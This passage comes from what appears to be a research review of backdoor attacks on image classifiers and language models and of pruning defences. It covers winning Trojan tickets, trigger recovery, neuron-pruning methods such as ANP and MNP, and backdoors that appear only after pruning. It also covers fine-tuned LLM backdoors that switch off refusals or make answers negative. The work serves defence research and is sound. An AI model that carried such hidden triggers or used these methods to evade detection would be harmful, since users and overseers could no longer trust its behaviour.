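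The objection is plausible because a network with hardly any weights can't distinguish many images, so it tends to default to one class, and the basic attack makes class 1 the best default. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the 500 poisoned images come evenly from all ten classes, the attack relabels 450 of them from other classes to class 1. Class 1 then has 5,450 images and every other class has 4,950, so a network that has learned only how common each label is will predict class 1.

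The way the ASR changes during pruning also fits a network that gives nearly every image the same label. Chen and colleagues report on their project page that clean accuracy and the ASR both fall fairly low as sparsity increases, until at a certain sparsity the ASR "surges" while clean accuracy stays low. If the trigger were just sturdier than ordinary features, we would expect its effect to fade slowly. The ASR would jump suddenly if a nearly constant network changed its usual answer to "class 1". But a real trigger detector could also reappear, because each round retrains the surviving weights from early values.

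The fine-tuning result also suggests that the winning ticket labels everything "class 1" instead of detecting the trigger. Ten steps of fine-tuning lowered its ASR, even though the training data contained the trigger. Labelling everything "class 1" is wrong for about 89% of the poisoned training set, so further training would quickly discourage it. However, fine-tuning might also weaken a real trigger detector. About 99% of the training images are clean, and with so few weights, training may slightly improve performance on them at the detector's expense.

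Fine-tuning kept the pattern of surviving connections and changed only the values of the weights, so the fall in ASR means the pattern alone isn't enough to preserve it. Chen and colleagues interpret the fall differently, as a sign that the pattern encodes most of the trigger, but that doesn't follow.

Other results count against the objection. The clean-label attack doesn't relabel any images, so it doesn't make class 1 more common, but Chen and colleagues report a similar peak in the ASR. They also found no winning Trojan ticket when they removed weights at random. If the objection were right, those networks should also have defaulted to predicting class 1 and scored a high ASR, assuming they were trained on the poisoned data after pruning.

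### The Trojan score

Somebody inspecting a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure the ASR. Chen and colleagues therefore needed another way to find the winning ticket among the many produced by pruning. They used the error barrier from the work on linear mode connectivity, here between a ticket and its fine-tuned copy:

$$S = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha\, m \odot \theta + (1-\alpha)\, m \odot \theta^{(k)}\big) \;-\; \frac{\mathcal{E}(m \odot \theta) + \mathcal{E}(m \odot \theta^{(k)})}{2}$$

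Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the error on the possibly poisoned training set, so computing the score requires neither clean data nor the trigger. Suppose a ticket misclassifies 88% of the training images, its fine-tuned copy 70%, and the worst mixture of the two 90%. The Trojan score is then $90 - 79 = 11$ percentage points. Chen and colleagues argue that without a backdoor all three errors would be about the same, so the score would be near zero. In their experiments, the ticket with the highest score was usually the one with the high ASR.

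But the score doesn't measure the trigger itself. The mixtures include the two networks at the ends, so the worst mixture is at least as bad as the worse of the two. This makes the score at least half the difference between their errors. In the example, that difference accounts for 9 of the 11 points. So the score is high whenever ten training steps greatly reduce the error.

When only 1% of the training images carry the trigger, their errors can change the score by at most one point. The rest comes from ordinary images, so the score mainly measures how quickly a ticket's treatment of them changes with more training. That may coincide with a high ASR and so be a useful warning, but it isn't evidence that the ticket detects a trigger.

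The score also misidentified a peak in attack success rate in two of ten runs with clean training data, and it failed to locate the winning ticket accurately in three of ten runs with the clean-label attack. Chen and colleagues chose ten steps of fine-tuning because the main ResNet-20 experiment needed at least seven to find the ticket reliably.

### Recovering the trigger from a ticket

A better reason to think that the ticket contains something specific to the trigger comes from trying to reconstruct the trigger. The method, based on an earlier one called Neural Cleanse, looks for a small pattern that pushes images into a given class. A mask $z$ says where the pattern goes and $\delta$ gives its colours, so a base image $x$ becomes

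$$x' = (1 - z) \odot x + z \odot \delta$$

For each class $t$, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x'; t)\big] + \gamma\, h(z, \delta)$$

where $\ell$ is small when the network gives $x'$ the label $t$, $h$ penalises large or irregular patterns, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. A backdoored network should need an unusually small pattern for the attacker's class, so the class with the smallest pattern becomes the suspect. By default, Chen and colleagues used 100 images of random noise as the base images, so they needed no photographs.

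The search gave the following results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Size is the sum of the mask's values, roughly a pixel count. The real trigger covers 25 pixels.

| Planted trigger | Size, full network | ASR of recovered trigger, full network | Size, winning ticket | ASR of recovered trigger, winning ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 196.8 | 71.4% | 68.0 | 91.2% |
| Coloured square | 78.7 | 48.0% | 29.8 | 99.6% |
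| Clean-label | 48.6 | 9.6% | 14.0 | 99.8% |

The search identified the correct class in all six cases. In some other experiments, it did so only with the ticket. When Chen and colleagues moved the coloured trigger to the bottom left corner, the search identified the wrong class with the full network but the correct one with the ticket, which gave a pattern with an ASR of 86.7%. On a set of faces with 1,283 classes, the full network again led to the wrong class, and the ticket's pattern reached an ASR of 67.0%. On handwritten digits, the patterns from both networks reached 100%.

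These comparisons may make the full networks look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues scored each pattern after cutting its mask to the size of the real trigger, which is 25 pixels on CIFAR images. This removes most of a pattern spread over 197 pixels but little of one spread over 30. The cut can't explain the whole difference, because the full network's largest pattern scored best and its smallest scored worst.

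The search can also fail. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) finds that Neural Cleanse can get stuck on mediocre patterns and miss the best one. A poor result on a full network may therefore mean only that the search missed a trigger the network responds to.

The scoring has a more serious gap. Chen and colleagues say they stamped the recovered patterns on test images and measured the ASR, but they don't say which network classified the images. It could have been the original full network or the ticket from which they recovered the pattern. The script in their published code takes a single model file for recovery and detection, which suggests but doesn't prove that they used the same network for both.

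If the patterns were scored on the full network, an ASR of 99.6% means that the ticket revealed a pattern that controls the original model. If they were scored on the ticket, it means only that the pattern controls a network of about 135 weights, which may be easy to control with many different patterns.

On the ImageNet images, a high score for a recovered pattern doesn't show that the search found the planted trigger. Chen and colleagues also recovered patterns from a sparse ticket with low clean accuracy and a low ASR for the real trigger, and these scored 99.6% for the wrong class and 97.3% for the attacker's class. The full network's pattern for the attacker's class scored 97.7%, almost as high as the winning ticket's 98.7%. The winning ticket's advantage was that it correctly identified the attacker's class.

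The sizes of the patterns are better evidence that the ticket's output depends on its input. If a network always output "class 1", the search would need no pattern for that class and would shrink the mask to almost nothing. The winning tickets needed patterns of 14 to 68 pixels. The size for the coloured trigger was 40.4 with 100 real photographs as base images, so the result doesn't occur only with noise. These sizes rule out a completely constant network but not a nearly constant one. The imaginary ticket in the earlier table would still need a pattern for the one image in 18 that it doesn't label "class 1".

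Chen and colleagues also pruned a network trained on clean data and ran the same search. The smallest pattern for any class had a size of 240, compared with 29.8 for the ticket with the coloured trigger. So heavy pruning doesn't automatically produce a class that needs only a tiny pattern. The ticket probably responds to the trigger, at least partly, but without $r_0$ we can't tell how much of its 94.49% is due to the trigger.

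### Is it part of the original network?

Even if the ticket detects the trigger perfectly, the original network may not use those weights to do so. By the time a CIFAR-10 network had 0.05% of its weights left, Chen and colleagues had trained it 34 times, for a total of 6,800 passes through the poisoned data. In the last training, it had only about 170 weights. They then removed a fifth of these and tested the rest, which had repeatedly adapted to the loss of other weights and no longer had the values they had in the original network.

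The result shows that poisoned training can fit the triggered behaviour, or something close to it, into very few weights. This agrees with the argument that detecting a coloured square is a very simple rule to learn. But the detector might have relied on thousands of weights in the full network and moved into fewer with each round of training.

Other pruning methods can help to separate these possibilities. Chen and colleagues report that two of them also produce winning Trojan tickets:

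- One-shot magnitude pruning trains the full network once and removes the smallest weights in a single step.
- SNIP removes weights before training, keeping those that would affect the loss most.

One-shot pruning gives the best evidence about the original network because, right after pruning, the surviving weights still have the values they had in the full network. If the trigger still works at that point, that part of the finished model is enough to carry it. But people often retrain a network after one-shot pruning, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained theirs. If they did, the test has the same weakness as the main experiment.

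A SNIP ticket can't be used to tell whether a small part of a trained network carries the trigger. SNIP prunes the network before training, so the ticket must have learned the trigger after pruning. Its success shows that a small network can learn the trigger without starting from the weights of a network that has already learned it.

Chen and colleagues found a winning ticket when they removed 10% or 20% of the weights per round, but not when they removed 40%. They suggest that 40% is too aggressive to preserve the trigger, but one-shot pruning removes far more in one step and still produced one. The winning ticket may instead depend on small differences between runs, which would fit a peak that appears only at certain sparsities.

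A clear test would apply the final ticket's mask to the original poisoned network without retraining. Keeping only those 135 weights would show whether they were already sufficient, and removing only them would show whether they were necessary and selective. Chen and colleagues report neither result.

The ticket's low clean accuracy doesn't show that it is selective either. Chen and colleagues call it a "purely bad" subnetwork on their project page, because it still responds to the trigger but performs at chance on clean images. But almost any 135 weights from an ordinary classifier would perform at about chance on their own, and they might still help the full network recognise ships and dogs.

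### Milder pruning in federated learning

In their federated-learning study, Yin and colleagues pruned much less, and their tickets could learn either the ordinary task or the trigger well. They put a 4-by-4-pixel trigger on 5% of the training images. When the trigger was a square of random colours, the retrained tickets had an ASR above 99% at every pruning level, for both networks and both datasets.

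Poison and pruning together reduced clean accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 images, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, removing 70% of VGG-16's channels lowered clean accuracy by only 2.1 points when the data were clean, but by 7 points when they contained the white-square trigger. The poisoned tickets were retrained on clean data before their clean accuracy was measured, so the extra loss comes from which channels survived. Perhaps pruning kept channels that served the trigger in place of some that ordinary images needed.

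Yin and colleagues also have better evidence that a backdoored ticket keeps the channels that matter most for ordinary images. They pruned a clean network more and more heavily and checked what share of the remaining channels were also in the backdoored ticket. The share rose with heavier pruning. Chance doesn't explain the rise, because a random ticket would on average contain the same share at every pruning level.

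In their proposed defence, the server uses its own clean data to fine-tune any ticket with an unusual mask before combining it with the rest. They argue that a false alarm only adds some computation.

### Backdoors that appear only after pruning

Later work on backdoors gives another reason not to assume that a pruned network behaves like the original. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in the weights most likely to survive magnitude pruning. The full network labels images correctly with or without the trigger, but the backdoor starts to work once a user prunes the network. According to the paper, most existing defences can't detect such a backdoor before the network is compressed.

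This is possible because many small weights can cancel a large one. Suppose the correct class leads the attacker's class by 4 points on a clean image. When the trigger is present, one large weight adds 6 points to the attacker's class and sixty small weights of −0.1 each take those 6 points away, so the trigger has no effect on the full network. Once pruning removes the small weights, the attacker's class wins by 2 points on triggered images.

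In this example, the large weight alone is enough to produce a behaviour that the full network doesn't show. Chen and colleagues' full networks did respond to their triggers, so this kind of attack doesn't explain their result. But a high ASR after pruning doesn't by itself show that the original network had a backdoor, let alone where it was.

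## Removing a trigger by cutting out neurons or weights

Chen and colleagues kept a tiny part of a poisoned network and checked whether the trigger still worked. The opposite experiment removes a part and keeps the rest, to test whether the trigger needs that part and whether the part affects little else. Researchers have mostly run this experiment to develop defences.

### Neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

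Gu and colleagues had found neurons in a street-sign network that were active, on average, only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found such neurons in face and speech recognition networks too, and tested what happens without them. They used three backdoored networks:

| Task | Trigger | Intended output | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
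| Recognising 1,283 people's faces | A particular pair of sunglasses | One chosen person | 97.8% | 100% |
| Recognising spoken digits | A noise pattern | The next digit | 99% | 77% |
| Detecting US traffic signs | A Post-it note | Any wrong class | 85% | 99.2% |

For the traffic signs, the ASR is the share of the network's clean accuracy that the trigger destroys.

Their pruning method needs clean inputs but not the trigger. The defender runs the clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron (here, a whole channel) in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.

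Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases as they removed neurons. The first neurons they removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect. They then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and the ASR fell sharply. This drop came after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. In the third phase, clean accuracy began to fall. When they stopped at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, the ASR was 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

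Pruning may have to remove these large shares of a layer even if only a few neurons carry the trigger. In a layer of 100 neurons, for example, 60 might always be silent, 10 might respond only to the trigger and 30 might respond to ordinary inputs. On clean inputs, the first 70 all have an average activation near zero, so the ten trigger neurons could come anywhere among them in the pruning order. The ASR might not collapse until nearly 70 neurons are gone.

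The results also concern only one layer. In earlier layers, the trigger may pass through filters that ordinary inputs need.

Liu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on clean data with "fine-pruning", which means pruning first and then fine-tuning:

| Task | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
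| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

One explanation for the weak results of fine-tuning is that the trigger neurons are inactive on all clean inputs. They therefore get no gradient from clean training, and their weights don't change. This fits the traffic-sign results well but not the face results. Fine-tuning alone eliminated the face backdoor, so it must have changed the network's response to the sunglasses through weights that clean faces also use. The trigger's effect may therefore depend partly on shared weights, even in a network with visible trigger neurons.

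### Looking for sensitive neurons

Removing only the quietest neurons can miss a trigger neuron that is slightly active on clean inputs. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) looked for a sign other than low activity. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited amount, choosing the changes that most increased the network's errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under changes of the same size, and most of these errors were predictions of the attacker's label, although no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the changes activating neurons that the trigger would normally activate.

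Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), looks for a mask that makes the network resistant to such changes:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $w$ and $b$ are their weights and biases, and $L$ is the loss on a small set of clean images. The mask $m$ has one entry per neuron, which multiplies all the weights leading into that neuron. The vectors $\delta$ and $\xi$ hold the changes to weights and biases, and $\epsilon$ limits their size. The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The second term is the masked network's loss under the most harmful changes, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

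Wu and Wang used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$. A neuron's weights can then grow to 1.4 times their normal size if its mask value is 1, but only to 0.4 times if its mask value is 0. The search therefore lowers the mask values of neurons that do damage when amplified. The method then removes every neuron with a final mask value below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength.

They tested ANP on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images. The figures are averages over five runs:

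| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 99.97% | 0.45% | 93.73% | 90.20% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 100% | 0.46% | 94.82% | 93.44% |
| Different trigger for each image, one target label | 98.49% | 0.88% | 93.89% | 92.62% |
| Different trigger for each image, several target labels | 92.88% | 0.86% | 94.10% | 92.79% |
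| Clean-label | 99.94% | 3.98% | 93.78% | 92.67% |
| Wave pattern over the whole image | 94.26% | 0.28% | 93.64% | 93.40% |

This required removing about 5% of the network's 4,810 neurons (233 for the blended pattern, for example). ANP did not retrain the network, so the remaining weights kept the values they had in the backdoored network. The result is therefore good evidence that the removed neurons, taken together, were necessary for the trigger in the original network. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that they were also fairly specific to the trigger.

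The choice of neurons mattered more than their number. When Wu and Wang searched for the harmful changes in ten steps instead of one, ANP removed 296 neurons from the network with the blended pattern, but the ASR was still 31%. They think the stronger search made too many neurons look suspicious. They also tried optimising the mask without harmful changes. Removing just over 5% of the neurons, in the order this mask ranked them, still stopped the patch trigger, but clean accuracy fell substantially because the ranking mixed trigger neurons with neurons needed to classify ordinary images.

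The necessary part can also vary in size between layers of the same network, so a description of a backdoor as small should specify the layer. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer reduced the ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.48%. The trigger apparently relied on a few neurons early in this network and affected many neurons later.

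### Filters that serve both tasks

A filter doesn't have to belong to either the trigger or the ordinary task. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured what each filter contributes to both. If $\theta_{-j}$ is the network without filter $j$, the two contributions are

$$\text{CLC}_j = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{-j}) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

$$\text{BLC}_j = L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_{-j}) - L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

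CLC stands for "clean loss change" and BLC for "backdoor loss change". $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on clean images with their correct labels, and $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. If removing a filter raises the clean loss by 0.3 and the trigger loss by 0.8, the filter helps with both tasks.

Li and colleagues examined ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor and found filters of this type, which they call hybrid. They also found filters that mainly serve one task and others that do little for either. They assume that different weights within a hybrid filter serve the two tasks, but their measurements of whole filters can't confirm this.

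They also found that most backdoor filters have larger weights than clean filters with the same effect on clean accuracy. Weight decay shrinks weights that do little to reduce the loss, so a filter that has large weights but hardly helps with clean images probably does something else. This may be one reason a trigger can survive the removal of small weights, as in the experiments that produced the winning Trojan ticket.

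Their defence, magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP), uses this difference:

1. Train a copy of the network to do badly on clean images, with a penalty on large weights. This shrinks the clean filters faster than the backdoor filters.
2. Search for a mask for this copy that keeps the clean loss low and penalises filters with large weights.
3. Search for a second mask, on the original network, that marks the filters on which clean accuracy most depends.
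4. Add the two masks and remove the 30 filters with the lowest totals from the original network.

Li and colleagues removed 30 filters from every network, which is about 0.6% of the filters in a ResNet-18 by Wu and Wang's count. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 99.4% to 4.0% and clean accuracy from 92.9% to 92.2% (averages calculated from the individual results). In the same comparison, the average ASR was 14.3% after ANP and 60.2% after fine-pruning. Some of the backdoors may have depended on fewer than 30 filters, since the number removed was the same for every network.

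Some backdoors were harder to remove. MNP left an ASR of 20.4% for DFST, an attack that manipulates the training process, and 9.7% for LIRA, which trains the trigger and the network together. Backdoors were also harder to remove when less of the training data was poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned images, MNP reduced the ASR of a patch trigger to 0.47% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. With 250 poisoned images, the ASR was still 10.4% after pruning, and clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Before pruning, the trigger worked at least 99% of the time in both networks, so one backdoor can be almost as effective as another but harder to separate from the rest of the network. MNP may also have chosen the wrong filters because the rarer poison affected their sizes less.

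### How reliable are the pruning results?

New defences usually outperform older ones in the papers that introduce them, and results for the same older defence can vary widely between papers. Two papers applied fine-pruning to a patch trigger in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using 1% of the training images as clean data. Wu and Wang report an attack success rate of 5.3% and a clean accuracy of 92.2%, while Li and colleagues report 25.3% and 81.5%.

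Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, compared 16 defences under the same conditions across eight attacks, three datasets and four network architectures. After 122,236 experiments, they concluded that most newer methods don't substantially improve on two early ones in overall performance or consistency. So the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers shouldn't be taken as typical of pruning.

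The loss of clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because pruning can damage a network that has no backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, therefore apply each defence to a second network as well. This "twin" has the same training recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to give it a working backdoor. If $c$ is clean accuracy and $P$ is the defence, the additional loss in the poisoned network is

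$$\big[c(\theta_{\text{pois}}) - c(P\theta_{\text{pois}})\big] - \big[c(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - c(P\theta_{\text{twin}})\big]$$

Suppose pruning lowers the backdoored network's accuracy by 3 points and its unpoisoned twin's by 2.5. Only half a point of the loss is then specific to the backdoored network. Xu and colleagues caution against attributing even that half point to the removal of the trigger, because the two networks may differ in accuracy before pruning.

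In their tests, ANP lowered the twin's accuracy by 2.49 points. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. A loss of a few points therefore doesn't show that the trigger shared neurons with the ordinary task.

The audit also found that BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the ASR on the test set, which a real defender can't measure without the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that ignores the ASR, ANP's damage to the twin rose to 6.44 points. A small, selective part may exist in such a network even if a defender has no good way to know when to stop pruning.

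A falling attack success rate (ASR) can also mean that the whole network is failing. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested fine-pruning on networks that locate objects in photographs. In three of them, the ASR fell below 50% only at pruning thresholds above 50% to 70%, where the networks' ordinary performance had also collapsed, so pruning did not selectively remove the backdoor.

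*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a backdoor's features may remain in the network even after a defence has made the attack success rate very low, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate them.

### Removing attention heads from BERT

Pruning has been less successful with language models. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested it on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their two triggers were a sentence structure that begins with a subordinate clause, such as "when...", and a biblical or poetic style, neither of which relies on a fixed word or phrase.

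They compared six ways of choosing attention heads to remove:

- Gradient-based pruning removes the heads whose weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean data.
- Gradient-based pruning with sparsification adds a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning.
- Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance, from 20% of the heads in early layers to 80% in late ones.
- Randomised pruning removes heads at random and combines several of the resulting models.
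- Reinforcement-learning pruning treats the removals as a series of decisions, mixing random choices with the removal of low-variance heads.
- Bayesian pruning removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty, estimated by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

Most of these methods remove heads step by step until accuracy on clean validation data falls below 85%. In the gradient-based version, the defender then fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data. Chapagain and colleagues measured the label flip rate, the share of negative reviews that the model calls positive:

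| Defence | Flip rate, sentence structure | Flip rate, style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-based pruning with sparsification | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise pruning | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Randomised pruning | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
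| Bayesian pruning | 37.4% | 29.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. The best pruning method for each trigger clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, but it beat fine-tuning with a higher learning rate by only 1.6 points for the sentence-structure trigger and 0.1 for the style trigger. The higher learning rate's results varied by almost 4 points in both cases. Randomised pruning achieved about two fifths of the best method's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from retraining or from generally disturbing the model, rather than from removing particular heads.

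Chapagain and colleagues' tables also don't include flip rates for an unpoisoned model. Rewriting a review in biblical style can make it harder to classify, so even a model without a backdoor would call some of these negative reviews positive. If it did so for, say, 20% of them, the drop from 35.4% to 28.1% would represent almost half of the trigger's effect.

### Pruning the ToxScreen models

Hughes and colleagues used pruning to test their hypothesis that backdoors are sparser and more localised than a model's general abilities. If the hypothesis is correct, pruning the right components should weaken a backdoor before substantially harming those abilities.

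They applied five kinds of pruning to their backdoored models:

1. removing whole attention heads
2. removing whole MLP layers
3. removing the smallest weights in the entire model
4. removing the smallest weights within each layer
5. removing weights at random

Each was tested at sparsities of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The *ToxScreen* models are fine-tuned versions of six language models: three from the Llama family (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and one each from Qwen3 (4 billion), OLMo-3 (7 billion) and Gemma-3 (12 billion). Hughes and colleagues measured the ASR with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question.

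They report results for two backdoors, one that stops refusals and one that makes the tone of answers strongly negative. The table gives their approximate averages at 50% sparsity. The last column is a calculation that subtracts the MMLU score of 0.25 expected from guessing, and it assumes an unpruned score of 0.58 for both backdoors:

| Backdoor | Parts removed | ASR before and after | Share of ASR left | MMLU after | Share of MMLU above guessing left |
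|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Attention heads | 21%, 10% | 48% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Refusal | MLP layers | 21%, 7% | 33% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Refusal | Individual weights | 21%, 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Negative tone | Heads or MLP layers | 46%, 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 58% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for the refusal backdoor when they remove whole components. They note that the models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score while the attack success rate fell by half or more. But a model that guessed every answer would keep 43% of the original score. After subtracting the effect of guessing, removing attention heads harmed the backdoor only slightly more than general ability. The difference was clearer when they removed MLP layers.

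The researchers conclude that the negative-tone backdoor is spread at least as widely through the network as general ability. The corrected figures for the two fell by about the same proportion, which is consistent with this. At 90% sparsity, the attack success rate even rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 0.24, the level of guessing.

The two backdoors may also differ because their tests require different levels of ability. An answer counts as a success on HarmBench only if it carries out the harmful request, which a damaged model may be unable to do even if the trigger still switches off its refusals. Writing something gloomy takes much less ability, so a negative tone can survive more damage. The refusal backdoor could therefore appear more fragile even if it is no more localised.

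The rise at 90% sparsity is also a warning sign. A model that has lost all its measurable knowledge probably writes badly broken text, perhaps with or without the trigger. Checking this would require running the pruned models on the same prompts without the trigger, as with Chen and colleagues' pruned image classifiers, but Hughes and colleagues don't report these results. They also name only HarmBench as the measure of ASR in this experiment, although it doesn't measure tone. Elsewhere, they use a language model to judge whether an answer is strongly negative.

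The averages also combine very different models. At best, the refusal backdoor worked on 82% of triggered prompts in Llama-3.1-8B but only 22% in Qwen3-4B. The negative-tone backdoor reached at most 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B, so these two models had almost no negative-tone backdoor to remove. Separate results for the models with strong backdoors would be more informative.

Even if the refusal backdoor is more fragile, the experiment doesn't show where in the network the backdoor is. Removing half of all attention heads or MLP layers is a very coarse test, and the trigger still worked some of the time afterwards.

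### When the trigger survives

If pruning fails to remove a trigger, there are at least four possible reasons:

- **The trigger is spread out.** Many units each contribute a little, as in the earlier example with sixty equal units.
- **The trigger is duplicated.** Two separate parts can each produce the behaviour, so the defender has to remove both. Measuring the effect of one filter at a time, as BLC does, can miss both parts because each seems unimportant while the other is present.
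- **The trigger is shared.** It depends on units that ordinary inputs also need, and removing them harms clean accuracy too.
- **The pruning criterion is wrong.** A small, selective part exists, but the method removes other units first.

Most of the experiments above can't distinguish between these explanations. ANP's ten-step search shows that a poor criterion for choosing neurons can make a backdoor look robust, because removing 296 badly chosen neurons weakened the backdoor less than removing 233 well-chosen ones. The negative-tone backdoor in the *ToxScreen* models might depend on a few neurons in each of many MLP layers. Removing whole layers would then destroy much of the model's general ability along with the trigger, and the backdoor would seem widely distributed although it used few neurons. An attacker can also train a backdoor to survive a pruning defence, as Liu and colleagues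 showed.

Researchers know the trigger, so they can distinguish between the explanations better than defenders can. They can rank components by their effect on the triggered behaviour, remove them in that order, and compare the result with removing random components of the same kind. If removing a few components stops the trigger and leaves clean behaviour intact, an earlier failure was due to the criterion used to choose components. If clean accuracy falls along with the attack success rate in every order they try, the trigger probably shares components with clean behaviour. Testing groups of components together can reveal duplicates. Researchers have begun to do this in language models, using causal tracing to choose which attention heads to ablate.

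## Which parts of a language model carry a trigger planted by fine-tuning

Studies disagree about which components of a fine-tuned language model matter most for a known trigger. An early study found the backdoor mainly in MLP layers near the input, while later ones found it in attention heads.

### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, planted backdoors in GPT-2 models of two sizes. The larger, GPT-2 Medium, has 355 million parameters in 24 layers. They fine-tuned it on paragraphs from books, 3% of which contained a three-word trigger phrase (such as "albert and james") and, later in the paragraph, a very toxic sentence. The smaller, toy models have 338,000 parameters in three layers and learned from lists of words without grammar. Each word in these lists is followed by one of the same sentiment,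 positive or negative, except that one positive word, the trigger, switches the list to negative words.

They replaced one module at a time (a whole attention layer or MLP layer) with its average output over inputs without the trigger. In the toy models, they measured the share of negative words among the ten highest-scoring next words after a positive word and the trigger. Before any replacement, this share was 35% in one model and 23% in another, which also had neutral words. Replacing any one of the three MLP layers reduced it to zero. Replacing the second attention layer raised it to 44% in the first model and 63% in the second.

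The toy task probably makes attention look less important than it usually is. The trigger was the last word of the test input, so the model could respond at that position without attention heads moving information about the trigger elsewhere.

For GPT-2 Medium, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigns to the generated text. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without. Averaging out the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19, but averaging out the MLP in layer 5 made no difference. Averaging out any single attention layer after the first left the ASR at 0.23 or more. Removing either module of the first layer made the text incoherent, and removing modules beyond layer 8 had no significant effect.

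Removing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12 and the rate without the trigger to 0.01. About two fifths of the trigger's effect remained, so the backdoor depends only partly on these layers. Their role is fairly specific to the backdoor, since removing them raised the loss on ordinary text only from 3.25 to 3.34.

To check the location, Lamparth and Reuel tried to restore the backdoor with something much simpler than an MLP. They collected a module's outputs on the test inputs and found the directions $a_i$ along which these outputs vary most, called the principal components. They then replaced the whole module with a matrix built from the first one or two:

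$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the module, $r$ is the number of directions (the rank of the matrix), and $\sigma_i$ is an adjustable scale. If $r = 1$, $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $h = (1, 2)$, then $a \cdot h = 2.2$ and the replacement outputs $1.1a$, or $(0.66, 0.88)$. In the toy models, one direction of 64 numbers and one scale replace an MLP, which would have about 33,000 weights at the usual width.

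In the simpler toy model, replacing the first or third MLP this way reproduced the 35% exactly. Reducing the scale of the first MLP's replacement to 60% switched the trigger off, while negative words still led to negative words. But Lamparth and Reuel had tuned the scales to match the original model's outputs, including those on triggered inputs, so the match shows that a very simple operation at that place is enough to produce the backdoor, not that the original MLP performs it.

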